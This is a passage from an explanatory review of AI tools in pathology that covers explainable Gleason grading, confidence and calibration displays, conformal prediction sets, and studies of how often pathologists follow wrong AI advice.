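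Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience, helped build it. The images were 1,015 tissue microarray cores, which are small discs of tissue mounted side by side on a slide. Three pathologists outlined areas of each core and labelled them with criteria from an agreed list, such as "individual glands" for pattern 3, "cribriform glands" for pattern 4 and "cords" for pattern 5.

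The network then learned to assign one of these criteria, or benign tissue, to every pixel. The criterion determines the Gleason pattern, so an area labeled as cribriform glands is pattern 4 by definition. This makes the explanation faithful in a way that a heatmap isn't, because the system derives the pattern only from the criterion. The pathologist still can't see why the model considered the glands cribriform, but she can look at them and judge whether they are.

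Mittmann and colleagues kept the annotators' disagreements in the training data instead of taking a majority vote. If two of the three annotators called an area "poorly formed glands" and the third called it "individual glands", the model's target for those pixels was 67% for the first label and 33% for the second. These labels correspond to patterns 4 and 3, the two in dispute in the borderline core.

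Researchers compared GleasonXAI with the same kind of network trained directly on Gleason patterns to check that naming criteria didn't make the grading worse. The Dice score they used is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 means a perfect match. GleasonXAI scored 0.713 and the direct model 0.691, each averaged over three training runs. The gap is small and comes from one test set, so it is safer to conclude that the explanations didn't reduce accuracy than that they improved it.

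The annotators also disagreed more about their reasons than about the Gleason pattern. Excluding background, all three chose the same pattern for 61% of pixels, but the same criterion for only 45% and the same detailed description for 30%. A pathologist may therefore agree with the AI's grade but not with its stated reason, and her disagreement with the reason doesn't necessarily mean the grade is wrong.

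Agreement was especially poor on rare features. For single cells, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.145. GleasonXAI assigned some probability to single cells and comedonecrosis (dead tissue at the centre of a tumour nest), both pattern 5 features, but never ranked either as most likely. The natural criterion for the red speck in the example core is "single cells, no gland formation", so GleasonXAI would tend to give a different one. That criterion would probably still belong to pattern 5, since most of the model's confusions were between features of the same pattern, and the pathologist could then get the right pattern with the wrong explanation.

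The model did better on common features, but unevenly, with an accuracy of 73.8% for individual glands and 44.4% for poorly formed glands, the lowest among the criteria it predicted. The annotators agreed moderately well on whether a core contained poorly formed glands, with a mean kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.61 for individual glands. Early trials on whole-slide images were promising, but the model still needed work, particularly because it over-called pattern 5. Some of the pathologists who tried Google's assistant had found that kind of mistake especially alarming.

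The pathologists supplied GleasonXAI's annotations and terminology, but Mittmann and colleagues didn't have anyone grade biopsies with its help. The team states that this approach increases users' confidence and trust and can shorten reading time, citing other studies for both claims.

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) takes a similar approach with a newer kind of model. It starts from a large encoder already trained to summarise tissue images, splits the encoder's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and links them to six named structures, including poorly formed and fused glands, cords and comedonecrosis. A grading network built on these features matched a conventional one on biopsies it hadn't seen and outperformed it on images from another hospital. It agreed with three pathologists nearly as well as they agreed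 with each other. Like GleasonXAI's, these results are for the model alone.

### Explanations in sentences

Other systems give written reasons for their results. *PathNarratives* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a way of recording pathologists' reasoning, which was tried on colorectal tumours. Eight pathologists annotated 174 whole-slide images in two layers. The decision layer held diagnoses, such as "moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma", and the reason layer held the features behind them, such as "cribriform" or "rod-shaped nuclei". Marking the lesions took an average of 1.7 minutes per slide, and adding detailed reasons took 46 minutes. A tool for labelling similar areas together later reduced this time a great deal.

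The team trained one network to classify patches and another to write a caption for each suspicious area. Training on finer diagnostic labels raised the classifier's accuracy from 79.56% to 85.26%. These figures are for the classifier alone on patches from four slides, and no pathologist used it for a diagnosis in that test.

The team showed the eight pathologists the AI's output for a test slide and asked them to rate their trust and confidence in it. The average rating rose from 3.88 for the classification to 4.63 with visualisations and further detail. In a separate comparison, which added written reasons and then a map of how annotators had moved around the slide, the average rose from 4.25 to 4.38.

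Eight pathologists gave ratings on a five-point scale, so these averages are consistent with totals rising from 31 to 37 points in the first comparison and from 34 to 35 in the second. If so, the second rise is equivalent to one pathologist raising their rating by one point. The first rise is larger, but the same eight pathologists had annotated the dataset, so they may have favoured it, and the captions they rated used terms they had helped to record. The study had no comparison group and didn't link the ratings to whether the AI was right.

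Zhang and colleagues print several of the model's captions beside the pathologists' originals. In one, the model described reduced cytoplasm, thickened chromatin and a sieve-like pattern, and concluded that the tissue was a moderately differentiated adenocarcinoma. The pathologist had described a low-grade adenoma, a benign growth that can later become cancer. Someone reading only the model's caption would find specific, professional reasons for the wrong diagnosis.

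The automatic score for the captions, BLEU, doesn't reliably detect wrong reasons either. It measures how many word sequences two texts share. In another example, the model gave an irregular arrangement of glands as its reason, while the pathologist had given invasion into the submucosa (the layer beneath the bowel lining). Because both texts ended with the same diagnosis, the caption still scored 0.45, which Zhang and colleagues would count as good similarity.

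An explanation may also fail to reflect how the system reached its result. In PathNarratives, one part of the system classifies the patches and another then writes the caption from the same image features. The diagnosis doesn't depend on the caption, so the caption may describe tissue that is present without describing what led to the classification. GleasonXAI avoids this problem because it derives the Gleason pattern from the criterion.

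Innani and colleagues make the same point about newer models that connect images with language. These models can label an area in pathologists' terms or draft a rationale, but they mainly describe what is in the image rather than which features drove a prediction. This limitation matters most for predictions such as survival or response to treatment. For example, a sentence about dense inflammation might be accurate but unrelated to why the model predicted a good outcome. For a Gleason grade, the pathologist can at least check the description against the rule for the pattern.

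Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symb-xMIL* that heatmaps highlight influential regions but don't explain how findings in different parts of a slide lead to one prediction. Their method measures how closely a slide-level model's behaviour matches decision rules that people can read, such as "grade group 4 if there is pattern 3 and any pattern 5" for a prostate biopsy. If the model followed that rule, the pathologist would know that the result depended on the speck and that rejecting it should change the grade. She would also need to see how well the rule fitted the model, because a loose fit could mislead her.

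Neither these newer text methods nor the criteria-based graders come with a test in which pathologists read the same cases with and without the explanation. Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies of explanation methods in pathology and say the field still needs studies of how pathologists use explanations in diagnosis.

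## Confidence shown for a slide or a region

Confidence cues are meant to show a pathologist how often an AI tool is right about biopsies like the one on her screen. A heatmap or a list of criteria may help her see what the tool responded to, but not how often it is right.

The section on Gleason grades described a borderline core whose small, doubtful glands could put it in grade group 2 or 3. A tool could show its confidence about this core in several ways.

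| Display | What it might show for this core | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Slide-level probability | "Cancer: 99%" | Any doubt about the grade |
| Bar of grade probabilities | Grade group 1: 5%, 2: 48%, 3: 38%, 4: 7%, 5: 2% | Which glands are in doubt |
| Regions shaded by confidence | Strong colour on the clear glands, pale colour on the small ones | What the doubt means for the grade |
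| "Uncertain" label | "Low confidence" | Which grades are possible |
| Set of possible grades | "Grade group 2 or 3" | Which of the two is likelier |

A low probability of cancer can indicate high confidence. "Cancer: 3%" indicates fairly high confidence that the slide is benign, while "Cancer: 50%" favors neither diagnosis. The brightness of an attention map doesn't indicate confidence, because it only ranks patches within one slide.

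Labels such as "low confidence" depend on how the developers calculate confidence. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. On the core above, that gives 48 − 38 = 10 percentage points. If the other four grade groups had 13% each, the highest probability would still be 48%, but the score would be 35. The score is a sensible measure of uncertainty between neighbouring grades. But the tool's screen showed it as a percentage, and a pathologist could easily take "10%" for the chance that the tool is right, which the tool estimates at 48%.

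### Calibration, and how a new scanner can spoil it

A tool is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose a laboratory scans ten biopsies on its usual scanner and again on a new one, and the tool gives each biopsy the same grade both times but with different confidence.

| Biopsy | Confidence, usual scanner | Confidence, new scanner | Is the grade right? |
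|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| 2 | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| 5 | 80% | 95% | No |
| 6 | 60% | 85% | Yes |
| 7 | 60% | 85% | Yes |
| 8 | 60% | 85% | Yes |
| 9 | 60% | 85% | No |
| 10 | 60% | 85% | No |

On the usual scanner, the tool is right on four of the five biopsies at 80% confidence and three of the five at 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated. On the new scanner it is still right on seven of the ten, so a laboratory that checked only accuracy would not notice a problem. But its confidence is now 15 points too high for the first five biopsies and 25 points too high for the rest. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group, is called the expected calibration error, and here it is 20 points.

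Ten cases are far too few to measure calibration in practice. A tool that is right 60% of the time would get at least four of five cases right about a third of the time, so it could be mistaken for one that is right 80% of the time.

Confidence can shift like this because the tool's last step turns raw scores into percentages that sum to 100 across the grades it was trained to assign. With only two grades, a gap of 1.4 between their raw scores gives 80% and a gap of 2.9 gives 95%. Darker staining or a sharper scanner can widen the gap without changing which grade scores highest. This step doesn't measure whether the slide resembles the training slides. As Pocevičiūtė and colleagues point out, the typical model always predicts one of its predetermined outcomes, even when it lacks evidence for any of them.

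Developers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a number called the temperature before the last step. Dividing by 2 would lower the 95% above to about 81%. Finding the right temperature requires cases with known diagnoses, ideally from the laboratory that will use the tool. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology image models, tested 20 pairings of a training hospital with a receiving hospital on lymph-node images. Average calibration error varied about twice as much between receiving hospitals as between training hospitals (standard deviations of 0.043 and 0.020). A temperature fitted at the training hospital made calibration at the receiving hospital worse in 16% of the combinations tested.

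*MVC-Bench* (2026) tested seven calibration methods on models that interpret several kinds of medical image. The methods that worked best on familiar data often weren't the best on data from elsewhere, especially for retinal images. A vendor's calibration figures are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a model will be at a hospital that supplied none of the data.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful cue. A tool that is right on 70% of biopsies and shows 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the pathologist decide which results to doubt.

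### From marked regions to a whole slide

Confidence in a region is harder to interpret than confidence in a slide, because a slide has many regions and tumour may occupy very few of them. Suppose a tool divides a lymph-node slide into 1,000 patches, 5 of which contain tumour. It marks 95% of tumour patches (its sensitivity) and 1% of normal ones (its false-alarm rate). On average it will mark 4.75 tumour patches (0.95 × 5) and 9.95 normal ones (0.01 × 995), so only about one mark in three is right.

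The developers could raise the threshold so that the tool marks only patches with higher scores. The figures in the lower two rows are invented but follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True marks | False marks | Marks that are right | Tumour-free slides with a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 1% | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% | Almost all |
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 4 | 1 | 80% | 63% |
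| Very strict | 60% | 0.01% | 3 | 0.1 | 97% | 10% |

The last column assumes that false alarms occur independently. Real ones cluster around immune cells and damaged tissue, so fewer slides would have any than it shows. Even so, a tool needs a rule for combining patches, such as a minimum size or the attention layer described earlier, rather than calling a slide positive whenever one patch is.

The stricter thresholds do little harm when a deposit covers five patches, since the tool will probably still mark some of them and the pathologist will see the rest when she zooms in. They do much more harm when a deposit fits inside a single patch, because the tool would miss 5% of such deposits at the loose threshold, 20% at the strict one and 40% at the very strict one.

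The percentage beside a mark can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the developers calibrated the tool on equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so that a patch with a score of 95% was 19 times as likely to be tumour as normal. On the slide above, normal patches outnumber tumour patches by 199 to 1, so the odds that a patch with that score is tumour are 19 to 199. That is a chance of about 9%, which makes the displayed score about ten times too high.

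Thresholds can also fail to carry over between hospitals. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes tests of whether a model called BRAVE could rule out cancer on frozen sections, the quick slides prepared during an operation. On 101 of their own cases, the developers chose a threshold that ruled out 68 without missing a cancer. At three other centres, the same threshold ruled out 1,062 of 1,994 cases, and 98.9% of those were benign, which leaves about 12 cancers. For biopsies, the team again chose a threshold with no misses, then applied it to new cases as they arrived at one hospital. Of the cases it ruled out, 95.3% were benign, so about one in 21 wasn't. Pathologists read every case, so these errors affected no patients. The error rate for biopsies would be hard to accept if nobody else looked at the ruled-out cases, although the paper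 describes the exclusions as safe.

### A set of possible grades

Conformal prediction is a way of turning a model's probabilities into a set of answers with a known error rate. The pathologist or the laboratory first chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, and the method makes the set as large as it needs to be. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied it to prostate biopsies. A version of their procedure, for a laboratory that wants 80% confidence, works like this:

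1. Set aside biopsies that have a reference grade and that the developers didn't use for training. Suppose there are 99 in each grade group.
2. For each of these biopsies, subtract the probability that the model gave to the reference grade from 1. The result is an oddness score. If the reference grade was 3 and the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. For a new biopsy, try out each grade in turn. For grade group 2, which the model gives 48%, the score is 0.52.
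4. Count how many of the 99 biopsies with that grade have a score at least as high. Add the new biopsy itself and divide by 100.
5. Keep every grade for which this share is above 20%.

For the borderline core, the calculation might go as follows.

| Grade group tried | Model's probability | Oddness score | Share at least as odd | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 | 3% | No |
| 2 | 48% | 0.52 | 40% | Yes |
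| 3 | 38% | 0.62 | 30% | Yes |
| 4 | 7% | 0.93 | 12% | No |
| 5 | 2% | 0.98 | 5% | No |

The screen would show {grade group 2, grade group 3}. At 67% confidence, the cutoff would be 33% and only grade group 2 would remain. At 90% confidence, the cutoff would be 10% and the set would also include grade group 4. The set can also be empty, which usually means the biopsy looks very different from the training data.

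The guarantee is that, over many biopsies like the ones set aside, at least 80% of the sets will contain the reference grade. It holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. But it is an average, as *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes explicit, so it doesn't mean that this particular set has an 80% chance of being right. Sets for difficult biopsies can contain the reference grade well under 80% of the time if sets for easy ones contain it more often. Olsson and colleagues ran the calculation separately for each grade, which prevents easy grades from offsetting hard ones, but easy biopsies can still offset difficult ones within a grade. The reference grade itself came from one expert for most of their test biopsies. If two experts would grade the core differently, the set doesn't show which of them is right.

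*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have collected, and the one it did collect may be unrepresentative by chance. Olsson and colleagues had only 24 calibration biopsies in grade group 5. With that many, prediction sets meant to include the correct grade 80% of the time would typically include it between about 72% and 88% of the time, and the laboratory wouldn't know the true rate.

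### What the sets looked like on real biopsies

Olsson and colleagues trained their system on 6,951 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial and calibrated its prediction sets on another 837. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the AI alone made 14 errors in telling cancer from benign tissue. With conformal prediction at 99.9% confidence, it made one error and gave a warning, in the form of the answer "benign or cancer", for 175 biopsies (22%). The AI alone was wrong on at most 14 of those 175, so at least 92% of the warnings were for biopsies it had classified correctly. That many warnings could be acceptable if the AI were working alone, but a pathologist who sees one on every fifth biopsy, and finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten, may stop paying attention to them.

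Grading was much harder. Of the 354 biopsies with cancer, the AI alone gave 117 (33%) the wrong grade. At 80% confidence, the sets left out the reference grade in 62 cases (18%), and another 7 were empty. In 132 cases (37%) the system gave a single, correct grade, and in 153 (43%) it gave several grades that included the right one. Of the 93 biopsies in grade groups 2 and 3, only 11 got a single correct grade. The system therefore rarely settles the grade of a borderline core.

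A lower confidence level doesn't help much with this. At 67%, which allows an error rate of up to 33%, the sets missed the reference grade in 28% of grade group 1 biopsies, while the AI's single predicted grade was wrong in only 15%. The team then tried 85% for grade group 1 and 67% for the others, which brought the overall error rate down to 20%. A laboratory could set these levels according to how harmful each mistake would be.

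The team also compared the sets with the votes of 23 experts on 87 biopsies from a study by Egevad and colleagues. At 80% confidence the sets covered 83% of the individual votes, and at 67% they covered 65%. Sets with more than one grade typically had two. Olsson and colleagues conclude that the system's uncertainty closely approximates the experts'. The overall coverage is close to the confidence levels, but this doesn't show that the larger sets were for the biopsies on which the experts disagreed, which a pathologist would want to know.

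On 179 biopsies of rare tissue types, the AI alone made 44 errors and the conformal system made 3. The conformal system avoided most errors by answering "benign or cancer" for 143 biopsies (80%). It never gave "benign" as its only answer for the 108 benign lesions that resemble cancer. When it gave a single answer, it was wrong in 3 of 36 cases, about 8%, although the laboratory had asked for 99.9% confidence. Declining to choose is a good response to unfamiliar tissue, but a single answer from the same system shouldn't reassure a pathologist who suspects that the tissue is unusual.

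The guarantee also failed when the team trained the system on slides from one scanner and tested it on 449 slides from another. The system made more errors than allowed at every confidence level. A laboratory could use such excess errors to detect a change in its set-up. The team estimated that 49 slides would be enough to detect the change of scanner, and 10 to 12 a change of both scanner and laboratory. But this check covers the set-up as a whole, so a pathologist couldn't use it to learn whether a particular biopsy was affected.

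*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) applies the method to whole-slide images of lung cancer. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the sets reached the intended coverage on every dataset it tested, including tissue images, and that more accurate models tended to give smaller sets. This suggests that better models would make the sets more useful. No published experiment appears to have had pathologists grade biopsies with and without such a set on the screen.

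### What pathologists did when they saw confidence

Pathologists saw a confidence cue in each of the following three studies, but none had a group that saw the AI's result without the cue.

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to tell two types of liver cancer apart on 80 slides. Each pathologist worked with and without AI in a crossover design, with at least two weeks between sessions. The pathologist chose a patch of tumour and uploaded it, and the tool returned a heatmap and a probability for each type. Accuracy was 89.8% without the tool and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool's help raised the odds of a correct diagnosis about fourfold when the tool was right and cut them to about a quarter when it was wrong.

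The probabilities therefore didn't stop wrong advice from misleading the pathologists. They may still have reduced its effect, if a wrong answer shown at 55% misled fewer pathologists than one shown at 95%, but Kiani and colleagues didn't break the results down by probability.

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues looked at confidence separately. Eight French pathologists classified 115 biopsies of the larynx as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that can become cancer), or invasive cancer. This was also a crossover study with a washout of at least two weeks. With AI, the screen showed the predicted category, the confidence score, a "high" or "low" label and a heatmap that the pathologist could switch off.

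On slides with high AI confidence, the pathologists' agreement with the reference standard rose from a linearly weighted kappa of 0.731 without AI to 0.809 with it. On low-confidence slides it barely changed, from 0.522 to 0.533. The team says that the confidence score guided the pathologists. It may have, but the AI was probably right more often on the high-confidence slides, so following the AI would have helped there even if nobody had looked at the score. The low kappa without AI on the low-confidence slides shows that pathologists also found those slides difficult.

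The cue looks less helpful in the readings where pathologists missed cancer. They missed invasive cancer in 35 of 312 readings with AI, compared with about 54 without it, so the AI helped overall. In 19 of the 35, the AI had missed the cancer too. These 19 readings came from only six slides, all labelled "low confidence" on screen. In five of the readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when reading without AI. The team concludes that the less experienced pathologists didn't take the score into account, and suggests a pop-up alert for low-confidence results.

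Five readings are few, and pathologists sometimes change their minds between two readings anyway. Still, the study shows that a label isn't enough to prevent this kind of error, even among pathologists who had received a video tutorial and a written guide. It can't show how many more cancers they would have missed without the label.

The pathologists sometimes overruled the AI even when its confidence was high. The AI classified three cases of high-grade dysplasia as cancer, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. They also downgraded some cancers to high-grade dysplasia although the AI had correctly classified them, usually with high confidence. They seem to have relied at least partly on their own view of the tissue.

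BRAVE's reader study comes closest to testing confidence shown by region. Eight pathologists read 239 breast cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI display showed a probability and what the paper calls a "confidence heatmap". With AI, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) rose from 0.885 to 0.951, and average time fell from 158 to 133 seconds. The pathologists' confidence in their own diagnoses rose from 8.1 to 9.2. The gains are large, but the study can't show whether they came from the probability, the heatmap or the AI's result. The AI made no errors on the biopsies, so that part of the study couldn't test whether confidence helps pathologists notice a wrong result.

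Bertram and colleagues showed a confidence value beside each marked cell in their study of dog tumours, but they couldn't isolate the effect of those values either. Researchers have therefore hardly tested region-level confidence on pathologists, and no study seems to have tested it on its own.

### A comparison from breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to separating the effects of each part of the display, though they used ultrasound images rather than tissue slides. The 28 participants, mostly radiologists with some oncologists and other clinicians, diagnosed ten images at each of five stages: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, with a percentage for each diagnosis added, with the suspected tumour also outlined, and with areas also marked as high or low confidence. The AI was right 81% of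 the time.

When the AI's highest percentage was below 90%, participants agreed with it less (by 0.19 points on a five-point scale), trusted it less (by 0.16) and took longer than when they saw no percentage. This is some evidence that clinicians respond to low confidence. However, the images with low confidence were probably harder, so participants might have hesitated over them anyway. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

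The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. Trust rose by 0.10 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence, which is reported as significant, and by 8.7 points with low confidence, which is reported as far from significant. It would be very unusual for only the smaller of two such differences to be significant, so there may be an error in the table. The study compared mental demand and stress between stages, but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether marking areas by confidence made anyone more accurate.

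### Does shading invite neglect of the rest?

A pathologist who sees some regions shaded has to decide how carefully to search the others. An unshaded region may have scored very low for tumour, scored just below the threshold, or not been analysed because it contained too little tissue. Most displays would make these look the same. If the threshold were 50%, regions with a 2% and a 45% chance of tumour would both be blank.

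Skipping unmarked tissue can look reasonable because it rarely contains tumour. Before the tool runs, one patch in 200 contains tumour. With the loose threshold above, the tool leaves about 985 patches unmarked, and on average 0.25 of them contain tumour, or about one in 3,900. With the strict threshold, the rate among unmarked patches is about one in 1,000. A pathologist who moves quickly through unmarked tissue will very seldom miss tumour as a result, so experience will teach her to do it. But if the only tumour on the slide is a tiny deposit that the tool left unmarked, she can find it only by searching that tissue.

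The lymph-node studies described earlier give indirect evidence. Steiner and colleagues' readers probably searched unmarked slides less. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that a pathologist in their trial skipped a micrometastasis because its marks were only yellow and orange. If so, graded colours can lead pathologists to neglect weakly shaded regions as well as blank ones. One case can't establish that, and outlines in a single colour might have led the pathologist to ignore all marks after enough false alarms.

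A direct test would need slides on which the tool had missed a deposit. Researchers could show some readers plain outlines and others the same outlines shaded by confidence, then compare how many missed deposits each group found. They could also log which parts of the slide each reader enlarged, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for prostate slides, to see whether readers with shading spent less time on tissue the tool had not outlined.

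## How often pathologists follow wrong AI advice

Pathologists may follow an AI tool they rate poorly, or check every result from one they say they trust, so measuring reliance requires recording their decisions both with and without the AI. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* mentions a small study by Meyer in which pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how many correct diagnoses would become wrong because of such trust.

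Pathologists make fewer mistakes when they follow correct AI advice, but reliance does harm when a pathologist gives up her own correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

### Three biases on one piece of tissue

Suppose a pathologist is estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before a genetic test, and the true figure is 22%. She estimates 20% unaided, and the AI estimates 40%.

A pathologist who reports 40% just because the tool gave that figure shows automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such commission errors from omission errors, where the user overlooks something because the system didn't flag it.

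She might instead look carefully, decide that 40% is too high and settle on 30%. This is anchoring, in which a number shifts a person's judgement towards it even when they don't accept it.

Confirmation bias arises when the AI's advice agrees with what the pathologist already thinks. Suppose she estimates 32% unaided and the AI's figure is 35%. Both are too high, but because they agree, she stops looking and reports 34% with more confidence than before.

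Researchers see only the numbers pathologists give, so they can't easily tell how a pathologist reached an answer. A final answer of 30% could come from anchoring, from hastily accepting part of the AI's advice, or from a second look that would have led to 30% even without the advice.

### The weight of advice

The usual measure of reliance on a numerical estimate is the weight of advice:

weight = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

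In the first example, this is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5, so the pathologist moved halfway to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means that she ignored it and 1 that she adopted it. The weight has no value when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also use a normalised form that stays between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

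The table gives both for five possible final answers, with an initial estimate of 20% and advice of 40%.

| Final answer | Weight of advice | Normalised weight | Correct side of 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.25 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | No |
| 45% | 1.25 | 0.83 | No |

The normalised form doesn't show the direction of the change. A pathologist who moves away from the advice, to 15%, still gets a positive score. If her initial estimate and the advice are both 40% and she ends at 30%, she scores 0.5, although she can't have moved towards the advice.

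The last column matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The true figure here is 22%, so the first estimate of 20% was slightly low but led to the right decision. Changing it to 30% would send the sample for a test that might wrongly come back negative. This is a negative consultation, in which wrong advice turns a correct first judgement into a wrong one.

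A weight of 0.5 isn't evidence of bias by itself. If the true figure had been 35%, a pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% after advice of 40% would have cut her error from 15 points to 5. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that people should generally move about halfway towards advice that is well meant and independent of their own estimate, but usually move only about 30%. The problem arises when pathologists give good and bad advice the same weight.

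### Twenty-eight experts and a tool that was often wrong

Rosbach and colleagues ran one experiment and published three analyses of it. The first was *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). The 28 online participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician who worked in a pathology department. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the tumour cell percentage on 20 image patches, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The patches came from three public collections of breast and bowel cancer images, whose cell labels supplied the reference percentages.

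In each round, participants assessed half the patches with a ten-second countdown. The software blurred the image after 7.5 seconds, but they could still enter an answer.

The AI was a working model trained on one of the three collections. It detected cells accurately on about half of the patches and made large errors on the rest, because those images differed from its training data. The team considered this more realistic than inventing wrong predictions. The participants therefore saw the kind of mistakes a tool makes in an unfamiliar laboratory, but probably far more of them than a laboratory would tolerate.

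The panel beside the patch showed the AI's percentage and two example cells, the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell that the model had detected with the most confidence. A slider added coloured dots to the patch, rust red for tumour cells and teal for others. The panel gave no confidence figure for the percentage, so participants had only the dots and the tissue itself to judge whether it might be wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that the example cells, which count as an explanation, may have increased reliance, but the study could not test this because nobody saw the percentage without them.

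| | Without timer | With timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average normalised weight, all estimates | 0.48 | 0.54 |

AI reduced the average error from about 14.4 points to 12.0, a statistically significant difference. Everyone had the AI in the second round, so practice with the task may account for part of the gain.

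Of the 560 assisted estimates, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations, meaning that the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% but the AI's figure and the final estimate were both on the wrong side. In another 29 cases, the first estimate was on the wrong side and the participant followed the AI to the correct one. By this count, the AI worsened slightly more decisions about sequencing than it improved, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance, but a lower average error still doesn't establish whether a tool improves the decisions based on the estimates.

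The chance that a pathologist follows wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many for which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for all ten or so of the patches it handled badly, participants received wrong advice 280 times, and the 38 cases are 14% of that. If it was on the wrong side for only five patches, the share is 27%. Leaving out the cases in which the participant was wrong from the start would raise the share further.

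For the same reason, I wouldn't make much of the match with other specialties. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11%, and they take this as a sign that automation bias is robust. But the rate depends on how often each system is wrong, so two tools could produce the same 7% even if their users differed greatly in how readily they followed wrong advice. The team also concludes that pathologists were largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted them, because the pathologists switched to the AI's side in only 67 of 560 estimates. To support that conclusion, the team would need to divide by the number of estimates where the AI disagreed with the pathologist, not by all 560.

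### How much of the shift did the AI cause?

*Stuck on Suggestions* also reports a regression that predicts each participant's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's figure. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44, which the paper describes as moderate anchoring.

Part of that weight of advice would probably appear even if participants hadn't seen the AI's estimates. Suppose the true figure is 50%, a participant's first estimate is 30% and the AI's estimate is 48%. If some of her first error was due to chance, her second estimate two weeks later will tend to be nearer the truth, say 42%. Her weight of advice is then (42 − 30) ÷ (48 − 30) = 0.67, even though the AI didn't influence her. The experiment didn't include a second round without AI, so it can't separate this effect from anchoring. Some of the 38 negative consultations may also come from ordinary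 inconsistency between two readings of a difficult patch.

An analysis in the paper's appendix gives the best evidence that the AI's advice really influenced participants' estimates. When the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, its weight was 0.74. When it was further from the truth, its weight was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). Drift towards the truth could produce much of the 0.74, but it doesn't explain the 0.30 well, because in those cases the participant's own estimate was already closer to the truth. So participants probably gave some weight to bad advice, though less than the overall weight of 0.44.

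### Time pressure, experience and confidence

The countdown didn't change how often participants made negative consultations, which was 19 of 280 in each condition. It seemed to make them rely more on the AI in general, as the average normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Someone with ten seconds to assess a patch may rely more on a number that is already on the screen.

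Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the average error in the negative consultations rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. The evidence for this is weaker. Each group had only 19 cases and the errors within each group varied widely, so the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily have arisen by chance.

A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for the time pressure of a pathologist's working day, as the team acknowledges. In a laboratory, that pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, and a pathologist can spend longer on a hard case by hurrying through the easy ones.

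More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The normalised weight fell by 0.06 with each step up the experience scale (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and over 15), or 0.18 from the lowest group to the highest. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the estimate is uncertain at the low end of the scale. Lower reliance isn't necessarily better judgement, because experienced pathologists may also ignore correct advice.

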